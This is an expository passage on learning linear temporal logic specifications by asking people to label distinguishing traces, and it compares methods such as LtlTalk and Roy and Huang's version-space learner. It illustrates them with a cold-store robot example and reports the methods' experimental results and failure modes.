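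Real conflicts are harder to resolve. Suppose the owner says that the door must always be closed, and one of ten demonstrations is p p ∅. The robot may have been careless, in which case Gp is right, or the owner may have forgotten to mention an exception for deliveries, in which case Gp is wrong. A learner that requires a formula to be true on every demonstration rejects Gp. Janaka's solver can still accept it when using the discounted score, because the solver requires only a score above zero on each trace, and Gp gets one on p p ∅. This probably explains why, with that score, Gupta and colleagues more often obtained formulas that were false on some of the traces.

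Showing the owner the formula may not help, because someone who can't write LTL often can't judge it either. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to make judging the formula easier by having the language model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula expresses. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

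## Asking for labels that separate the rivals

People can often judge a run even when they can't judge a formula. The owner of the cold store may have no opinion on Gp or p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp, but probably knows whether the robot did something wrong if it kept the door closed for three steps and opened it at the fourth. A learner can therefore choose traces itself and ask the owner to label them.

### Distinguishing traces

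A distinguishing trace for two formulas is a trace on which one is true and the other false. Either label rules out one of the two.

The shortest nonempty trace that separates Gp from p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp is the single step p. Gp is true on it, while p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp is false because there is no second or third step. To label this trace, the owner has to say whether a run that stops after one step with the door closed is acceptable, and the answer can mislead the learner. An owner who cares only about the first three steps may accept the run because the robot did nothing wrong in it. The learner then discards p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp and keeps Gp, although this owner wants p ∧ Np ∧ NNp, which uses the weak next operator N and requires the door to be closed at whichever of the first three steps exist.

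The trace p p p ∅ is a more natural question because the owner decides directly whether the robot may open the door at step four. Accepting the trace rules out Gp, and rejecting it rules out both three-step formulas. No shorter trace with at least one letter separates Gp from p ∧ Np ∧ NNp.

One label can also remove many rivals at once. After the demonstration p p p, the class of thirteen formulas still had eight different languages. The one-letter trace p splits them evenly, because Fp, p, FGp and Gp are true on it and the other four are false. If the owner accepts it, the trace ∅ p splits the remaining four, because Fp and FGp are true on it and p and Gp are false. The trace p ∅ then separates the two formulas in either pair. If the owner instead rejects the first trace, two more questions are again enough, so three labels always suffice. Two labels can't always be enough, because two yes-or-no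 answers can distinguish at most four languages.

### Questions about formulas and questions about runs

In an older method, the equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole formula, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a trace that the formula classifies wrongly. Camacho and McIlraith built such a learner for LTLf. It proposes a smallest formula consistent with the counterexamples so far, and increases the size limit when none fits. With a program as the teacher, the learner needed between 5 and 11 counterexamples for each of six small targets, such as p U q. Camacho and McIlraith prove that the number of queries is at most exponential in the size of the target. They also remark that a trace on which two candidate formulas disagree is as informative as a counterexample, in the sense that it always reduces the number of candidates.

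A person would find equivalence queries much harder to answer than a program does. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured signals, would keep an agent safe and let it finish a game of capture the flag. Their answers were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. This bias is particularly harmful in equivalence queries, because a mistaken yes ends the learning with a wrong formula. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried using active learning to teach the participants. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who received this training and people who didn't.

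In *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) show users behaviour instead. A user of their tool, LtlTalk, describes a task for a simulated robot in a sentence and demonstrates it once. The tool generates five candidate formulas, constructs a small world and a short run that distinguish the top two, and asks the user to accept or reject the run. For "take one red item from (7,4)", the tool showed the robot picking up a green item there. The user rejected this, which ruled out the candidate that allowed any colour.

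To get negative examples from a single demonstration, LtlTalk relies on the assumption that users stop as soon as the task is complete, so every shorter beginning of the demonstration counts as a failure. This works well for errands. The tool found the right formula in 38 of 50 runs with the assumption and in 16 without it. In the cold store, however, the demonstration p p p would produce the negative examples p and p p. Gp holds on both, so it would be ruled out, while XXp would remain. Gavran and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only tasks that a finite run can complete, which excludes Gp.

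Over 50 runs, LtlTalk asked an average of 2.4 questions. The right formula was at the top of the initial list in only 15 runs, so the questions made a large difference. But the questions can only narrow down the five candidates, and in the 12 runs that failed, the right formula wasn't among them. Ten of those runs came from two tasks whose formulas had size 5, one more than the limit. When Gavran and colleagues raised the limit, one of the two tasks still failed. In that task, the user wanted an item from each of two places, and the tool returned a shorter formula that also required the visits to happen in a particular order.

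A learner that assigns a probability to each formula can ask about the runs it is least sure of. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot performs the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to one half. If it is unsure whether the plate must come before the bowl, it places only the bowl and asks whether that was acceptable. In a user study, 27 people each gave two demonstrations and judged three such runs. All of them taught the robot to set the table correctly, but the most probable formula was exactly right for only 14 of 21 people on one task and 2 of 6 on another. In simulations with equal numbers of runs, a robot that learned from demonstrations alone was about as confident, but its formulas were further from the true one.

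### How Roy and Huang's learner works

Roy and Huang combine distinguishing traces with a complete list of candidates. Their learner works as follows:

1. It obtains labels for a few initial traces.
2. It generates all formulas up to a given size and nesting depth, smallest first, and keeps those consistent with the labels. This is the version space.
3. It takes a smallest consistent formula as its hypothesis and compares it with a rival from the version space.
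4. If no trace distinguishes the two, they are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
5. Otherwise the teacher labels a distinguishing trace. If the label contradicts the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.
6. The learner removes every formula that contradicts the new label and returns to step 3.

The teacher never sees a formula. After each label, the learner only has to filter the list it already has, rather than start a new search.

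To find a distinguishing trace, the learner first tries all short traces. With three propositions, these are the 4,681 traces of up to four letters, including the empty one. If they all fail, it rewrites both formulas letter by letter, a technique called progression. After each letter, the rewritten formula states what the rest of the trace has to satisfy:

- p becomes true if the letter contains p, and false otherwise;
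- Xφ becomes φ, together with the condition that another step exists;
- Gφ becomes Gφ ∧ φ′, where φ′ is the rewritten form of φ;
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The table applies these rules to the cold-store formulas, with simplifications. The last two columns give the verdicts if the trace ends at that point.

| Letters read | Gp becomes | p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp becomes | Gp | p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
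| none | Gp | p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp | true | false |
| p | Gp | p ∧ Xp | true | false |
| p p | Gp | p | true | false |
| p p p | Gp | true | true | true |
| p p p ∅ | false | true | false | true |

A trace distinguishes the formulas if the verdicts differ. The search tries shorter traces before longer ones, so it returns a shortest distinguishing trace. It abandons a branch when the two rewritten formulas are identical. For example, a first letter ∅ turns both into false. Only finitely many pairs can arise, so if the search finishes without finding a difference, the formulas are equivalent. In the worst case the number of pairs is doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, but the search usually stops after far fewer.

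Roy and Huang allow the empty trace, which already distinguishes the two formulas in the first row of the table, so their learner could ask the owner whether a run with no steps is acceptable. A person may not know how to answer that, though a program can. Requiring at least one letter, as Roy and Huang do for simulated environments, would still produce the one-letter trace p. A learner that questions people might do better to prefer traces about as long as the demonstrations.

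### Which rivals to compare, and when to stop

The learner can compare its hypothesis with the smallest rivals first, or with those that behave most or least like it on a set of random traces. In a fourth order, called split, the learner counts how many candidates accept each distinguishing trace and favors a trace that divides the candidates as evenly as possible, as in the example with eight languages.

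Under the exhaustive stopping rule, the learner keeps asking questions until it can't distinguish any remaining rival from the hypothesis. If the target is in the searched class, the final hypothesis is equivalent to it, because correct labels never remove the target from the version space and every formula left there is equivalent to the hypothesis. Each question removes at least one language, so a class with m languages needs at most m − 1 questions after the initial sample.

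That bound is far too pessimistic for large classes. Roy and Huang tested the learner on 20 targets for which any trace was allowed ("free" traces) and 16 in simulated environments. Each run began with ten random traces, and a program given the target supplied the labels. With the exhaustive rule, all 720 runs identified the target, up to equivalence on the allowed traces, whichever order the learner used. When it took the smallest rivals first, the learner needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond the initial ten for free traces and 2.5 in environments. The second figure is probably too low because it was calculated by subtracting ten from the average total, but some environment runs used only five labels in all, presumably because their random traces included duplicates that didn't count.

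Larger targets needed more labels, from 10.6 in total for two nodes to 20.9 for seven. The seven-node runs generated 3.9 million formulas on average. It would take 22 labels to reduce that many candidates to one by repeated halving. Fewer could suffice because many of the candidates are equivalent, but the learner clearly removes large parts of the list with each label. The order of rivals changed the average number of labels by at most 3%.

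A stopping rule that takes less computation compares the hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question, but it often stopped too early.

| Order of rivals | Free runs that succeeded (of 100) | Environment runs that succeeded (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 | 40 |
| Most similar first | 64 | 40 |
| Least similar first | 100 | 41 |
| Split | 100 | 64 |

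Comparing the most similar rivals first targets the formulas that are hardest to rule out, but these are often equivalent rewritings of the hypothesis, such as q ∧ p for p ∧ q. If all three rivals are equivalent to the hypothesis, the learner stops without requesting a label, even though the version space still contains formulas that a label could rule out. The exhaustive rule avoids this with few additional labels, on average at most 2.5 for free traces and 3.8 in environments.

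### Wrong formulas that pass random tests

An engineer who can't compare all rivals might test the final formula on random traces instead. Roy and Huang tried this on the results of the three-rival rule. For free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21.

In 20,000 simulated runs with random actions, none of the wrong formulas that passed had an estimated error above 0.2%. At an error of 0.2%, 60 tests have only an 11% chance of finding a mistake, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500 tests. This is consistent with the statistical guarantee for 60 successful tests, which only limits the error to at most 5%. But these formulas still disagree with the target on some possible runs, which are rare for a robot that wanders through an office at random but may occur every day for one that pursues a goal.

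No test can separate formulas that are equivalent relative to the environment, since they disagree only on traces it can't produce. Roy and Huang's guarantee for environments is therefore weaker. The learner finds a formula that agrees with the target on every trace the environment can produce, but it may disagree elsewhere. With the exhaustive rule, only 30 of the 80 environment runs returned the target formula itself, compared with 85 of 100 free runs.

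Suppose the cold store has a mechanism that opens the door whenever the robot docks, so no run contains the letter {p, q}. Gp and G(p ∧ ¬q) then agree on every possible run, because both reject any run in which the robot docks. If the owner later removes the mechanism, a controller built from Gp can let the robot dock with the door closed, but one built from G(p ∧ ¬q) will never let it recharge.

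Camacho and McIlraith saw a similar effect with ordinary labelled examples. They had an agent ship five orders in a fixed sequence and used their learner to find formulas that distinguish this behaviour from other sequences. The learner mostly returned formulas of size 3. Under one of them, order 5 isn't shipped until a certain number of stacks is available. This formula separated the behaviours perfectly under the rules of that planning problem, but it doesn't describe the sequence.

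Even the weaker guarantee needs a model of the environment that the learner can search completely. Roy and Huang's largest environment has 154 states. If the learner can only sample runs, failing to find a distinguishing trace doesn't show that none exists.

### Asking for hints as well as labels

A label doesn't show what was wrong with a run, so Roy and Huang's learner can also query the teacher in ordinary language. It might ask whether something required is missing, and if so, what. The answer to the first question points to a family of formulas, such as "eventually" and "whenever" rules. The answer to the second becomes a formula that every acceptable run must satisfy. For the service robot, the hint that a delivery must follow each pickup reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

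The learner can use a hint to rank the rivals, comparing the suggested ones first, or to prune the search, trying only the suggested formulas at first and widening it if none fits. The table gives the results for the general questions under the exhaustive rule.

| Hint | Labels, free | Labels, environments | Success, free | Success, environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 12.5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
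| Correct, ranking | 16.0 | 12.4 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, pruning | 14.6 | 10.5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Incorrect, ranking | 15.7 | 12.6 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Incorrect, pruning | 13.7 | 8.8 | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |

Ranking is safe but saves almost nothing here. It helps more with the three-rival rule, where correct hints raised the number of successful environment runs from 40 to 64. Pruning saves up to 16% of the labels and about a fifth of the candidates, but an incorrect hint can exclude the target. The learner then widens its search only if no suggested formula fits the labels, and a wrong formula often fits them. Specific hints carry the same risk. When Roy and Huang gave the learner incorrect specific hints that were as close to correct as possible, it succeeded in 58 of 100 free runs.

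One of their examples of such a failure depends on allowing the empty trace. The target was GFa, the supposedly incorrect hint was Fa, and the learner returned FGa. GFa implies Fa on every trace except the empty one, and GFa and FGa differ only on the empty trace. If every run has at least one step, the hint and the result are both correct.

Roy and Huang assume that someone has already translated the teacher's answer into a formula, and suggest that a language model could do it. Translators in published tests often got the meaning wrong, so ranking seems the better choice unless a person has checked the translation.

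### Mistaken labels and missing formulas

The simulated teacher in these experiments never made a mistake, but a real one will. The learner permanently removes every formula that disagrees with a label, so a single wrong label removes the correct formula for good. If an owner mislabels each trace independently with a probability of 5%, there is only a 44% chance that all 16 labels in a typical free run are correct. The questions may also be harder than average, since distinguishing traces can be odd borderline cases and the owner has to answer yes or no. The Bayesian method in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* also assumes perfect verdicts, but a label there only lowers the probability of the formulas that disagree with it, so later labels can restore them. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with human users to future work.

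The learner also needs a size limit, because without one it would never run out of rivals. In the experiments, the limit was always one node more than the size of the target, which nobody would know in practice. For seven-node targets, raising the limit from eight nodes to nine increased the average time from 9 to 70 seconds and the memory from 0.7 to 3.5 gigabytes. A version that used a SAT solver instead of a stored list needed only 0.6 gigabytes, but just two of its eight runs finished within ten minutes. It had already found the right formula in all eight and spent the remaining time ruling out other ways of writing it.

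If the limit is too low, the learner may still find a formula that agrees with every label. Suppose the owner wants the door closed for the first three steps and the limit is two nodes. Once the owner has accepted p p p and rejected p p ∅ and ∅ p p, Gp is the only candidate left, up to equivalence. With no rival to test it against, the learner stops without requesting a label for p p p ∅.

Finite traces impose a different limit, because no question about a nonempty finite trace can separate GFp from FGp. Over infinite words, any two LTL formulas that aren't equivalent differ on some lasso, so a learner could ask about lassos instead. For these two formulas, it could ask whether the robot may open and close the door on alternate steps forever. The owner can answer even though no one could record the whole run.
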